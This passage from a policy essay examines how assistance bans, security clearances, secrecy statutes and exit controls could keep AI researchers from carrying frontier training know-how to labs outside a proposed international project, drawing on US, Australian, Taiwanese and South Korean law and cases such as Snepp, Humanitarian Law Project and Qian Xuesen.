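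| Australia's 2024 law | Former defence staff, and any citizen or permanent resident who gives military training | Work for, or train, the military or government of a non-exempt country | No end date for trainers; the minister can release groups of former staff | 20 years |

Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations is the closest to the rule a joint project would need. It covers assistance with a technology, whatever the purpose. An American engineer who wants to help build a Chinese power reactor needs the department's specific authorisation, even if she has no reason to suspect a link with weapons. A general authorisation covers most work in a list of friendly countries, and she only has to report it. The definition of technical assistance includes "skills", "training" and "working knowledge", so it covers tacit knowledge in a way the deemed-export rule does not. Published information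 is exempt.

Prosecutions under Part 810 are rare. In the best-known case, Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited experts from the American nuclear industry to advise a Chinese state-owned power company. He pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The experts helped with civil reactors, and Ho's offence was arranging that help without permission, much as a recruiter for a foreign AI lab might.

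The State Department's arms-traffic regulations go further in one respect. A person who helps a foreigner design or use a weapon provides a defence service, even if she shares only public information. Under a similar rule, Ruth would still need permission to help a foreign lab apply a method she had already published.

Prosecutors applied this rule to three former American intelligence and military operatives who worked for a company in the United Arab Emirates, where they helped run hacking operations for the country's government. In September 2021 the three agreed to pay almost $1.7 million between them to avoid prosecution. The following year Congress passed the limits on former intelligence staff, which don't require prosecutors to show that the work was a defence service. A former officer who held a covered post may not take such a job during the restricted period without a waiver, and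 may never take one for the six countries on the permanent list.

Australia passed its law after reports that a South African flight school had recruited former Western military pilots to train Chinese ones. The law exempts work for close allies, including the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Australian pilots can therefore still work for those allies, and can apply for permission to work for other countries. The offence of giving military training applies to all citizens and permanent residents, including those who have never worked for the government. Only this part of the law resembles what a joint project would need for researchers at private labs, who have usually never held a government job.

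These laws burden civil liberties to very different degrees. A former intelligence officer chose a sensitive career in state employment, and anyone who joins now can find out about the restriction first. Ruth joined a private company to do work that was legal and admired, and the government would afterwards bar her from doing it for anyone else.

### Senator Hawley's bill and MIRI's draft

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have applied a ban of this sort to AI. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited Americans from doing AI research and development in China or with Chinese "entities of concern", and the government would not have had to show a military purpose. Fines would have reached $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company.

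The bill stalled in committee. Its breadth was an obvious weakness, because it also banned imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics said might make it a crime to download DeepSeek's free model. A joint project would need a narrower ban that covered only frontier training but applied to every non-member state. The bill shows that a senator could write a ban on AI work abroad in a few pages, and its failure shows how little support such a ban had when no treaty required it.

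The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create such a requirement. Under Article VIII(4), member states must not "assist, encourage, or share Banned Research", for example by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, providing controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration. A research division of the treaty body would decide which research is banned and which is only monitored. Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lies, which would give them more certainty than an American engineer at DeepSeek has now.

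Article VIII(4) binds states, so each of them would have to pass a law that binds people. The draft obliges a state to prevent banned research by anyone "within its jurisdiction" and to punish "domestic researchers", but it does not clearly oblige the state to punish a citizen who has emigrated to a non-member state and does the research there. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In principle, that could let any member state prosecute the emigrant, whatever their nationality. It would also put a machine-learning engineer in the same legal category as people who organise massacres, which few courts would accept without very strong evidence of danger.

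The gap matters because other countries' laws restrict their citizens abroad less than American law does. The European Union has controlled technical assistance since 2000, and its 2021 export regulation covers spoken advice and training. But the regulation covers help given outside the Union only if the person giving it lives or has a business in a member state. It therefore does not apply to a Dutch engineer who moves permanently to a foreign lab, and the Netherlands and Germany are two of Forethought's proposed founders. (China regulates employers instead, limiting the technical staff they may send abroad.) If only the Americans in an excluded lab's Amsterdam office faced prison for taking an offer from a foreign lab, that lab could still recruit their Dutch colleagues.

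### A lecture, a text message and some free code

A rule about "assistance" can easily bar Ruth from running a rival's training programme, but it also has to deal with smaller kinds of help.

Suppose she gives a public lecture in Singapore on why large training runs fail, and engineers from a Chinese military-intelligence laboratory attend. She has not performed a service for them in particular. If the laboratory pays her to give the same lecture to its staff, she has performed one and will need a licence. She may need it even if her slides are already online, because section 744.6 exempts published information only from its chip provisions. Part 810 would allow the nuclear equivalent of the paid lecture if she added nothing to the published material. But audiences usually ask questions, and the laboratory might be paying for her answers, which could go beyond that material.

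A researcher might get a text from a former colleague at a foreign lab asking why his training run keeps becoming unstable, and reply in two sentences. The support rule sets no minimum amount of help and doesn't mention payment, so the reply could be a crime if she knows that his employer is working for military intelligence, but not if she thinks he is building a translation app. Regulators writing a frontier AI rule without the military condition would have to decide whether to treat a two-sentence reply the same as a year's employment. They could reasonably exempt unpaid and occasional help, but then a determined adviser would claim that all her help was unpaid and occasional.

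Open-source code is a harder case. Ruth might fix a fault in a free program that thousands of organisations use to train models, including one that she knows is barred. Taken literally, the words "may assist or benefit" would cover her and nearly everyone else who maintains such software, which cannot be what BIS intends. American courts have also treated source code as a form of speech. A better test is whether she acts independently or at the barred lab's request. Under this test, she could repair the public program but not write a special version for the lab.

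Renouncing citizenship is the simplest way out of a rule that depends on it. An American normally has to do this in person before a consular officer abroad, and needs another nationality to avoid becoming stateless. Afterwards she is no longer a US person, unless she returns to the United States. Losing the right to live there is a serious loss, but a lab that badly wanted her could arrange a new passport and compensate her.

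A researcher who renounces her citizenship can still be prosecuted for assistance she gave before doing so. Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, became an Australian citizen and gave up his American citizenship. The United States has charged him over his alleged training of Chinese military pilots more than a decade ago, when, prosecutors say, he was still American. Australian police arrested him in 2022, and the Australian government approved his extradition two years later. He denies the charges and challenged the extradition decision in court. His case also shows the usual limit of these controls, since the United States could have him arrested only because he was living in an allied country.

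In theory, restrictions based on a former job avoid this problem, because a former intelligence officer's work history is the same whatever passport she holds. A joint project could similarly apply its rule to anyone who had worked on frontier training in a member state, which would cover Marek as well as Ruth.

### Humanitarian Law Project

Teaching and advice are speech, so an American ban on assistance would face a First Amendment challenge. The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", which includes training and expert advice, to a foreign organisation that the State Department has designated as terrorist. A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, and it sued because it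 feared prosecution.

The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. It agreed that the statute restricted what they could say, so it applied a stricter test than it uses for ordinary rules about conduct. But it accepted the government's view that even peaceful help can free an organisation's resources for violence and make it look legitimate. It also held that judges should give weight to the government's conclusions on national security, where hard evidence is often unavailable. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that nobody had shown how lessons in peaceful petitioning would lead to terrorism.

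The government could argue that its case is stronger for AI, because advice on a frontier training run contributes directly to what the treaty forbids, whereas the legal training for the PKK had nothing to do with bombs. If Congress may ban that training, it can presumably ban the advice too.

The facts of the case are much less helpful to the government. The statute applies only to organisations that officials have named after finding that they engage in terrorism, and a designated group can challenge the finding in court. Congress had found that such groups were so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helped them commit more. A foreign AI company sells lawful products to millions of people, and the harm its next model might do is only a forecast. The Court also relied on the plaintiffs' freedom to say what they liked independently of the PKK. It said it was not approving every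 future use of the statute, or suggesting that Congress could ban the same support for domestic organisations. The reservation about domestic organisations would matter for a covert project inside the United States.

The challengers could also cite data showing that, among the best models, compute matters far more than know-how, which makes it harder to argue that one engineer's advice is a grave threat. In 2010 the government faced no comparable statistics. Judges might still defer to the government, particularly if Congress had ratified a treaty, held hearings and made detailed findings about the danger of particular programmes. They would be less likely to defer on a ban that covered every AI company in every non-member state.

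The government could more easily defend a ban in court if it covered employment but not casual speech. Courts generally treat a ban on working for a particular foreign company as economic regulation. The Treasury Department already imposes such bans through sanctions. Once it blocks a foreign company, Americans may not provide services to that company, at home or abroad, and violators face up to 20 years in prison. Treasury could add a foreign AI lab to its sanctions list in a day if the president had declared a suitable emergency. This would be the fastest way to bar Ruth from working for one named lab, and it would apply regardless of what she knew about the lab's military customers.

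### Ruth and Marek's offers

Assume again that Ruth and Marek's company is American, that Marek has no green card, and that the lab in his home country is commercial and has no known military work. Both can accept under the law as of December 2026. Ruth will need a licence only if she learns that the lab's models will serve a weapons programme or, in the countries the rule lists, military intelligence.

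If the United States joined the project and passed a law modelled on Part 810, no US person could assist frontier training in a non-member state without permission. Ruth could still board the plane, but she would commit a crime on her first day at work. Prosecutors would only have to prove that she has the job, which her new employer may well announce, and not that she revealed any particular method. Advising the lab by video call from home would break the same law. The law would probably work best on someone like Ruth, who has strong ties at home. It would not stop her from joining a covert domestic project, which would need a separate ban.

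Marek is a US person too until he leaves. If he helps the lab with a training run during a video interview from his American flat, he breaks the law, but he can legally do the same work once he lands at home. Congress could close that gap by tying the duty to his former job, but his home government is unlikely to extradite him for working in its own lab. The United States could then punish him only if he travelled to a member state, so he would have a good reason not to come back.

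## Security clearances and secrecy obligations

A security clearance imposes duties on a researcher before she has seen anything secret, whereas a ban on assistance takes effect only when she starts helping a foreign lab. She accepts vetting and promises to keep classified information secret for life. In return, the government lets her see that information and take jobs that depend on it.

The MAGIC proposal calls for security clearances for people working inside its facility, and any joint project would probably use them. Researchers at excluded labs never accepted such secrecy obligations in exchange for access. They learned or invented their methods at private companies, so a government that wanted them to keep those methods secret would have to impose the obligation or pay them to accept it.

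### What a cleared person promises

To get access to classified information, an employee must pass a background investigation, sign a secrecy agreement and need the particular information for her work, according to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that oversees American government secrecy. Under the agreement, *Standard Form 312*, her duties last while she has access "and at all times thereafter", unless an official releases her in writing.

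A researcher who holds a security clearance must tell the government a good deal about her private life. The rules come from the Security Executive Agent (2017), who is the Director of National Intelligence. She must submit an itinerary for private trips abroad and usually wait for approval. She must report close ties with foreigners and, if she has Top Secret access, a marriage, a foreign bank account or a vote in a foreign election. She is also supposed to report colleagues who drink too much or seem to have unexplained wealth.

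Most of these duties end when she leaves.

| Duty | While she has access | After she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep classified information secret | Yes | Yes, for life |
| Submit her writing for review | At the CIA and some other agencies | Yes, if she agreed to it |
| Get approval for private travel abroad | Usually | No |
| Report close foreign contacts | Yes | No |
| Get permission to change jobs | No | No, apart from the limits on former intelligence staff |

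Even the travel rule does little to stop a clearance holder who doesn't plan to return. If she takes a trip her agency has refused, the directive provides for administrative action, such as revoking her clearance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with Top Secret clearance, told his employer he needed time off for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong with a large collection of secret files. Some countries bar holders of state secrets from leaving, but they need a separate legal power to do so.

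### Frank Snepp's book

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published a book about its work in Vietnam, where he had served, without submitting the manuscript. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had to hand over all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 in advances, and submit future manuscripts for review.

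The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that Snepp's book contained nothing classified. The majority held that this didn't matter, because Snepp had broken his promise by skipping prepublication review. They reasoned that a former officer may not realise which harmless-looking details would expose a source. Three justices dissented, arguing that Snepp hadn't damaged the interest the agreement protected if the book had revealed no secrets. Just Security has since criticised the Court for deciding the case without oral argument.

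The decision spares the government from having to prove that a secret got out, which might require officials to discuss other secrets in court. A company suing over its trade secrets has no such exemption, as xAI found when it sued.

But Snepp was easier to penalize than an AI researcher abroad would be. His money came from an American publisher, whereas a foreign lab would pay her in its own country, where an American court could not easily seize her salary. Prepublication review also covers only what she writes, and she could fix a failing training run without publishing anything. The Court also stressed that Snepp had signed his agreement voluntarily. It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on him even without an agreement, but he was a CIA employee, and most researchers at excluded labs have never worked for the state.

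### Secrecy by statute

A president cannot solve this problem by classifying a lab's training methods, because ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear data are the exception. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the Atomic Energy Act has covered nearly all data on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material since 1946, whoever creates them. Officials call such data "born classified" because the law controls them as soon as they exist. A private inventor may legally produce them but may not share them with anyone who lacks the right clearance, and in theory might not be allowed to keep the results.

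One episode closely resembles what would happen to an excluded lab. In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private research it had permitted on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. All four stopped. But there were only a few firms, the state had controlled the field for twenty years, and the firms had needed its permission to start. The government has since made it harder to classify private work. Under rules from 1998, the Energy Secretary or the deputy must make each such decision personally and in writing. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned laser enrichment of uranium.

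An AI version of the Act would close two gaps in the export rules. It could forbid Ruth to publish a listed method or to explain it to a fellow citizen working on a covert project at home. But it would govern only communication, so it would miss much tacit knowledge, as export controls do.

Congress would also have to define what the secrecy rules cover. The first draft of the 1946 Act left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. The drafters found it hard to draw that line, so the final version controlled almost everything. Frontier AI would be even harder to separate from the rest of AI, because medical imaging and chatbots share many methods and researchers have already published much about both.

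### The Progressive

It is also unclear whether such a law would survive in court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication under the Atomic Energy Act. He believed this was the first order of its kind in American history.

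Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that took large industrial facilities and a team of able scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe a constitutional right, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He ruled for the government because of this "disparity of risk".

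Warren's reasoning applies well to the joint project. Much of what AI researchers can take with them when they leave is knowledge of what failed, and MIRI's argument for a halt also rests on comparing a loss of freedom with a loss of everything. Having a specific statute to apply helped Warren, and Congress could pass one for AI.

However, the government dropped the case before any decision on appeal, after other people published essentially the same information. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued a private party for refusing to keep such data secret. The precedent is therefore a preliminary order from one trial judge, which did not keep the information secret.

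The government would also have a weaker factual case with AI. Everyone in Judge Warren's courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and he noted that only five countries had one, 26 years after the first test. A judge might reasonably ask why the government should silence a researcher about a method that rival companies may find within months. A law that covered a few named methods and expired unless Congress renewed it would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that made all work in the field secret from the moment it was created.

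### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government can already impose secrecy on private inventions outside the nuclear field. If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and keep the application secret (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the secrecy order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), which counted 5,680 orders in force. *Your patent sucks*, an informal video on patents, gives a figure of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

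Most secrecy orders concern work that the government paid for or has some interest in. Orders on purely private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, are much rarer, with 21 in fiscal 2013 and, by the video's count, 18 in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders were especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge but knew of nobody who had brought one.

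The power to impose secrecy orders is poorly suited to an excluded lab because it depends on a patent application. Labs generally keep their best training recipes as trade secrets, and a researcher who plans to leave has no reason to file. An application also can't contain her tacit knowledge. Heavier use of secrecy orders might discourage labs from seeking patents. When the Federation of American Scientists asked about inventions released from secrecy in 2018, the Patent Office had no record that any had later received a patent.

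### Buying a signature

The project could instead offer researchers money to sign a secrecy agreement. This would cost far less than paying them to stay out of frontier work, because they could still take other jobs. A payment of $100,000 to each of about 5,000 technical staff would total $500 million, a tenth of the yearly cost of replacing their salaries.

American courts might enforce such a contract more readily than a private noncompete clause. One of the dissenters in Snepp's case compared his agreement to a noncompete. The majority replied that laws meant to preserve competition did not apply to a contract the CIA had made under its statutory duty to protect secrets. If Congress gave the joint project a similar duty, its lawyers could make the same argument in California. The argument would be stronger for a promise of silence than for a promise not to work abroad, since Snepp had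 made only the first kind.

As with paid noncompetes, the researchers who matter most could refuse secrecy obligations. The project could offer them something they want more than money, such as a part-time advisory post with access to its research. But they would then learn new secrets and could still leave.

Scientists have sometimes kept quiet without being paid or legally required to. In 1940 physicists in the United States, led by émigrés such as Leo Szilard, withheld papers on nuclear fission before the government asked them to. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, dropped it, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Quist suggests that publishing the paper might have changed the German programme considerably. The physicists were a small group who feared Nazi Germany, whereas AI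 researchers are far more numerous and disagree about how dangerous their work is. Still, the episode suggests that researchers who believe in the reason for secrecy need much less policing.

### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies have started to vet staff more carefully, mainly to protect files. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery and planting a spy among the staff. Its recommendations included letting fewer people handle the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further the same year in *Situational Awareness*, calling for clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

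The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened staff vetting and put some rooms behind fingerprint scanners. Employees working on o1 had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared offices. This practice applies the government's need-to-know rule within a private company, and it reduces the information any one employee can take when leaving.

Official rules are still narrow. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on developers of the riskiest models to run background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights. The American defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, including standards on insider threats. Neither requires a government clearance for everyone who trains a frontier model.

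Japan has come closer to bringing private industry into a clearance system. Since May 2025, a new law has extended clearances from defence and diplomacy to sensitive economic information, such as weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains. With the person's consent, officials check their criminal record, debts, drinking, drug use and mental health, as well as the nationality of close family. A clearance can last up to ten years, and someone who leaks protected information can be imprisoned for up to five. However, the law protects information that the government holds and shares with companies, so it doesn't cover a training recipe that a Tokyo lab developed itself.

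The number of people who would need clearance is not a serious obstacle. American industry already has more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security. Another 5,000 would add about half of one per cent. But vetters make mistakes, and a single one can be enough to expose important secrets. Britain had cleared the spy Klaus Fuchs before he went to Los Alamos.

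### Foreign-born researchers and the right of appeal

Clearances would be hardest on a workforce that comes largely from abroad. More than half of doctorate holders in American computing and mathematical jobs were born in another country, according to National Science Foundation surveys. The share can be even higher on elite AI teams. When Meta announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, The New York Times reported.

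American rules normally reserve clearances for citizens, though a few foreigners with rare skills can get limited access. Green-card holders are excluded, even though the deemed-export rule treats them as Americans. Naturalised citizens can apply, but officials may refuse them for having close relatives in a hostile country.

People denied a clearance have little recourse. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's judgement. The Court said that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that officials should deny one when in doubt. The Navy did give Egan its reasons, a chance to reply and an internal appeal.

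Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that *Egan* was about the meaning of one statute and that officials have stretched it into a broad presidential power. Courts have mostly stretched it too. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that *Egan* bars even constitutional challenges to clearance decisions (Notice & Comment, *Clear Statements on Clearances*). The plaintiff, a former FBI employee named Lee, had alleged bias based on his race and national origin (FEDweek). Another appeals court applied *Egan* to a retaliation claim in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026).

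One promising exception is the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers and who sued when the government revoked his clearance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* describes a December 2025 ruling that judges may examine how officials revoked a clearance, including whether they considered the individual at all, but not the security judgement itself. The government appealed. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, backed Zaid before the appeals court heard the case in May 2026.

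Weak appeal rights would matter more in a joint project than they did at the submarine base where Thomas Egan lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. Egan could look for labouring work elsewhere. If the project were the only place allowed to do frontier research, denying a researcher a clearance, perhaps because her parents live in Shanghai, would end her career in the field. The project could reduce this harm with an independent appeals panel that can see the secret evidence. It could also accept vetting by any member state, as Los Alamos accepted Britain's vetting of British scientists, although this let in Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

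### Safety research and whistleblowers

Secrecy can make dangerous work more dangerous. The Manhattan Project used compartmentalisation, telling people only what their own task required. Quist reports that this significantly delayed the work at least once. It also allegedly nearly caused an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge.

AI safety research has so far depended heavily on outsiders and competitors checking each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A classified project could still invite cleared reviewers, but it would choose them itself, and academics without clearances could not repeat its experiments.

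A joint project need not classify everything. The Energy Department's 1998 rules list 14 areas of nuclear information that officials should presume open and only six they should presume secret. A joint project could similarly presume that safety findings are open. But some safety methods also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn them into popular products.

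Whistleblowers would face a greater risk than they do now, because a cleared researcher who gave classified evidence to journalists could go to prison. By comparison, until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after one researcher refused and journalists reported it.

A researcher bound by secrecy would still have some legal channels for reporting wrongdoing. The statutes that ISOO reprints protect federal employees who report it to an inspector general, even when the evidence is classified, but not those who give that evidence to the press. These channels work best when the inspector is independent of the people accused. The joint project would itself need an independent inspector, because the proposal by Scher and colleagues relies partly on whistleblowers to detect banned research.

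### Ruth and Marek without clearances

Suppose again that Ruth and Marek's company is American and that Marek has no green card. Neither has held a clearance, so clearance law does not prevent them from taking the foreign jobs.

If Congress passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, Ruth and Marek would both have to keep the listed methods secret, whatever their nationality. Ruth would have to be careful even in an ordinary job, because a medical-imaging company might want to use the same methods and its engineers would have no clearance. As with export controls, the United States could hardly enforce the obligation against Marek once he was home.

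The joint project might want to hire them both. Ruth could apply for a clearance and start work after some months of checks. Under American rules, Marek could get limited access at best, so the project would need its own rules to employ him fully. If it refused him, the lab at home would be his only chance to continue in the field. If Ruth resigned after two years, she would have to keep the project's secrets for life, but she would know far more than when she joined and could still travel wherever she liked.

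## Exit controls and how they have worked

Exit controls require people to get permission before leaving the country. Former members of classified projects, by contrast, must keep the project's secrets for life but can still travel abroad freely. Human rights law limits exit controls more directly than any other tool, because it protects the right to leave any country, including one's own.

### From notice to exit ban

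The mildest measure only requires travellers to report their trips. This does not prevent travel, but it may reveal that an engineer has visited a rival lab's city four times in a year. Under a prior-approval rule, she cannot travel unless an official agrees. An employer can impose the same control with less paperwork by holding her passport, as some Chinese state employers do. Border officers can also stop her on the day she travels, and a formal exit ban bars her from leaving until somebody lifts it.

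| Measure | Who decides | Warning | How she can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of travel | Nobody, since she only reports | A published or workplace rule | Seldom necessary |
| Prior approval | An agency or a panel | A published rule, then an answer to each application | A new application, or a court |
| Passport custody | Her employer | Often only an internal rule | Often only by asking the employer |
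| Border stop | A border officer, usually with a list | Often none before the airport | A hearing afterwards |
| Exit ban | A court, prosecutor or ministry | Varies, and some people learn of it at the airport | A court, if it has power to lift the ban |

Democracies use the harsher measures mostly because of a person's conduct. For instance, a judge who grants bail often takes the defendant's passport. The defendant can contest the charge, and the restriction ends with the case.

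Someone restricted because of her job has much less to contest. She did the work, nobody says it was wrong, and she will still know how to do it next year. A fair rule of this kind therefore needs an end date and a clear list of the jobs it covers.

### Taiwan's approval panel

Since 28 April 2023, Taiwan has required people who work on core technologies with state funding to get permission before they visit China or pass through it (Chung and Chin 2023). Article 9 of the law on relations with China extends this requirement for three years after the person leaves the job or the funding ends (Mainland Affairs Council, *臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*). A panel from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and other agencies decides each application.

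A separate regulation, the *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, determines who is on the list. A project counts if it concerns a listed technology and the government supplies more than half of its budget. At least five experts and officials review the project, and its leader attends to explain it. The funding agency then sends the immigration agency the names of the leader and of staff who know the technical secrets, and notifies each person named. The first list of technologies had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, according to *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien).

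An official flow chart, *從事涉及國家核心關鍵技術人員赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*, shows the procedure. The traveller applies at least seven working days ahead, with an itinerary and any invitation. Staff still on a project must give an accepted reason, such as a visit to close family or a work-related exchange, and a family emergency can shorten the wait. Anyone who travels without permission faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about $71,500 to $357,500 at 2021 exchange rates.

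The three-year limit looks sensible for AI. If shared progress ran at the 3.5-fold a year estimated earlier, three years would erase Ruth's tenfold advantage. But if a ban on frontier research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, she would still have a threefold advantage when the restriction ended.

The funding test is a bigger problem for a joint project, because investors fund most frontier labs and the rule would miss their staff. The Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, had a similar worry about industry before the rule passed. It argued that the plan would not do enough against trade secret theft and wanted it to cover more people (Taipei Times, 2021).

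The rule also covers only travel to China, so a Taiwanese engineer can fly to Singapore without asking the panel and meet a Chinese recruiter there. The application form for core-technology staff, *涉及國家核心關鍵技術業務人員（含離職或受委託、補助、出資終止人員）進入大陸地區申請表*, indicates that people who handle state secrets need a separate approval to leave Taiwan at all. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a draft that would also require legislators and people who know state secrets to go through the panel before any trip to China, according to Taipei Times (2025). Public evidence on refusals and fines is scarce, so it is hard to say whether the core-technology rule has kept any know-how in Taiwan.

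### South Korea's travel records

South Korea, one of Forethought's proposed founders, lets companies find out where their specialists travel but doesn't require the specialists to ask permission. Article 14 of the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), in its December 2022 text, allows a company with a designated strategic technology to ask the industry minister to designate its key specialists. A committee under the prime minister considers the request. The company may then sign contracts that bar these specialists from moving to the same kind of business overseas for a set period.

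The company can also ask for her immigration records if she consents or if there is a serious concern that the technology will leak abroad. The justice minister must supply them unless there is a compelling reason not to. The government had earlier planned its own database to track border crossings and job changes among staff with core technologies, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales*.

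These records would be most useful against an engineer who keeps her job in Seoul and advises a foreign competitor on weekends. If she has emigrated, her employer can learn from them only that she has left the country.

### American departure control

American law gives the government a much stronger power, but only over foreigners. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1185, foreigners may leave the country only under rules the president sets, while citizens normally need only a valid passport. Until 1978 the government could use this power only in wartime or a declared emergency. That year Congress removed this condition and the section's own penalties.

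The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States*, as of July 2026, lists 11 grounds for stopping a foreigner from leaving. Several concern conduct or court proceedings, such as being a fugitive or a witness in a criminal case. Another covers a foreigner whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" an enemy or potential enemy might use to defeat American or allied military operations. This ground can apply even if the person has broken no law and does not intend to help an enemy.

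The procedure has four steps.

1. An immigration officer who has reason to believe that a traveller fits one of the grounds stops her and gives her a written temporary order.
2. She has 15 days to request a hearing. If she doesn't, the order becomes final.
3. At the hearing she can bring a lawyer at her own expense, present evidence and question witnesses. The government may also rely on secret evidence that she never sees.
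4. A senior immigration official makes the decision, and she cannot appeal within the agency. The State Department can let her go at any time if it thinks this serves the national interest.

The regulations set no time limit on a final order. They also count everyone who isn't a citizen or national as a foreigner, including green-card holders, whom export law treats as Americans.

Parts of the text are old and still assign duties to the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which Congress abolished more than twenty years ago, and to the governor of the Panama Canal Zone. But the Department of Homeland Security has a parallel set of rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls of Aliens Departing from the United States; Electronic Visa Update System*. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, lists six prosecutions and five convictions for fiscal 2026 beside the text of section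 1185 in the U.S. Code's *Travel control of citizens and aliens* (2009). Those figures don't separate people leaving from people entering. The best-documented use of departure control against scientists was in the 1950s, under earlier versions of these rules.

### Qian Xuesen, 1950 to 1955

Qian Xuesen came to the United States as a student in 1935, worked on classified rocket projects and became a permanent resident in 1947, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (Hoover, 1955). He applied for citizenship in 1949, according to GALCIT, the aeronautics laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he was a professor.

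In 1950 the government cancelled his security clearance, accusing him of having joined the Communist Party. He had already planned a trip to China, which his Caltech colleague Frank Marble and Marble's wife, Ora Lee, described as a temporary visit to his ailing father (Marble and Marble, 1997). Officials seized technical papers he meant to take, and the immigration service detained him. It then ordered his deportation for hiding his alleged party membership.

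The government had ordered him to leave the country, but defence officials thought he knew too much to go, so it kept him there for five years. He could not travel more than 25 miles from the Caltech campus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frank Marble dies at 96; leader in development of rockets* (2014).

The United States delayed Qian's departure so that the secrets he knew would go out of date. A Navy security officer told Marble that he could keep his own clearance only if he avoided Qian socially. Marble ignored this, and sometimes drove the Qian family into the mountains, beyond the 25-mile limit. Qian kept his office, supervised doctoral students and wrote two books. The government let him publish while he was confined, and one of the books, *Engineering Cybernetics*, came out in New York in 1954. It dealt with automatic control, which anyone building guided missiles needs to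 understand.

The government revoked his order on 3 August 1955, and he sailed for China that September. He took no technical papers, because he feared they might give officials another reason to stop him.

The control deprived China of Qian's work for five years and kept him away from whatever American missile designers learned in secret during that time. It did little to reduce his general skill, which he was using every day. According to the Nuclear Museum, he led the development of the Dongfeng missiles in China. It is uncertain how much he sped up that programme, because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one.

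His treatment probably also drove Qian away when he might otherwise have stayed in the United States. He had applied for citizenship in 1949, but said on leaving that he had "no reason to come back". The former Navy secretary Dan Kimball called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". But Qian had lost his clearance, his reputation and his right to live in the country as well as his freedom to travel, so nobody can attribute his change of heart to the exit control alone.

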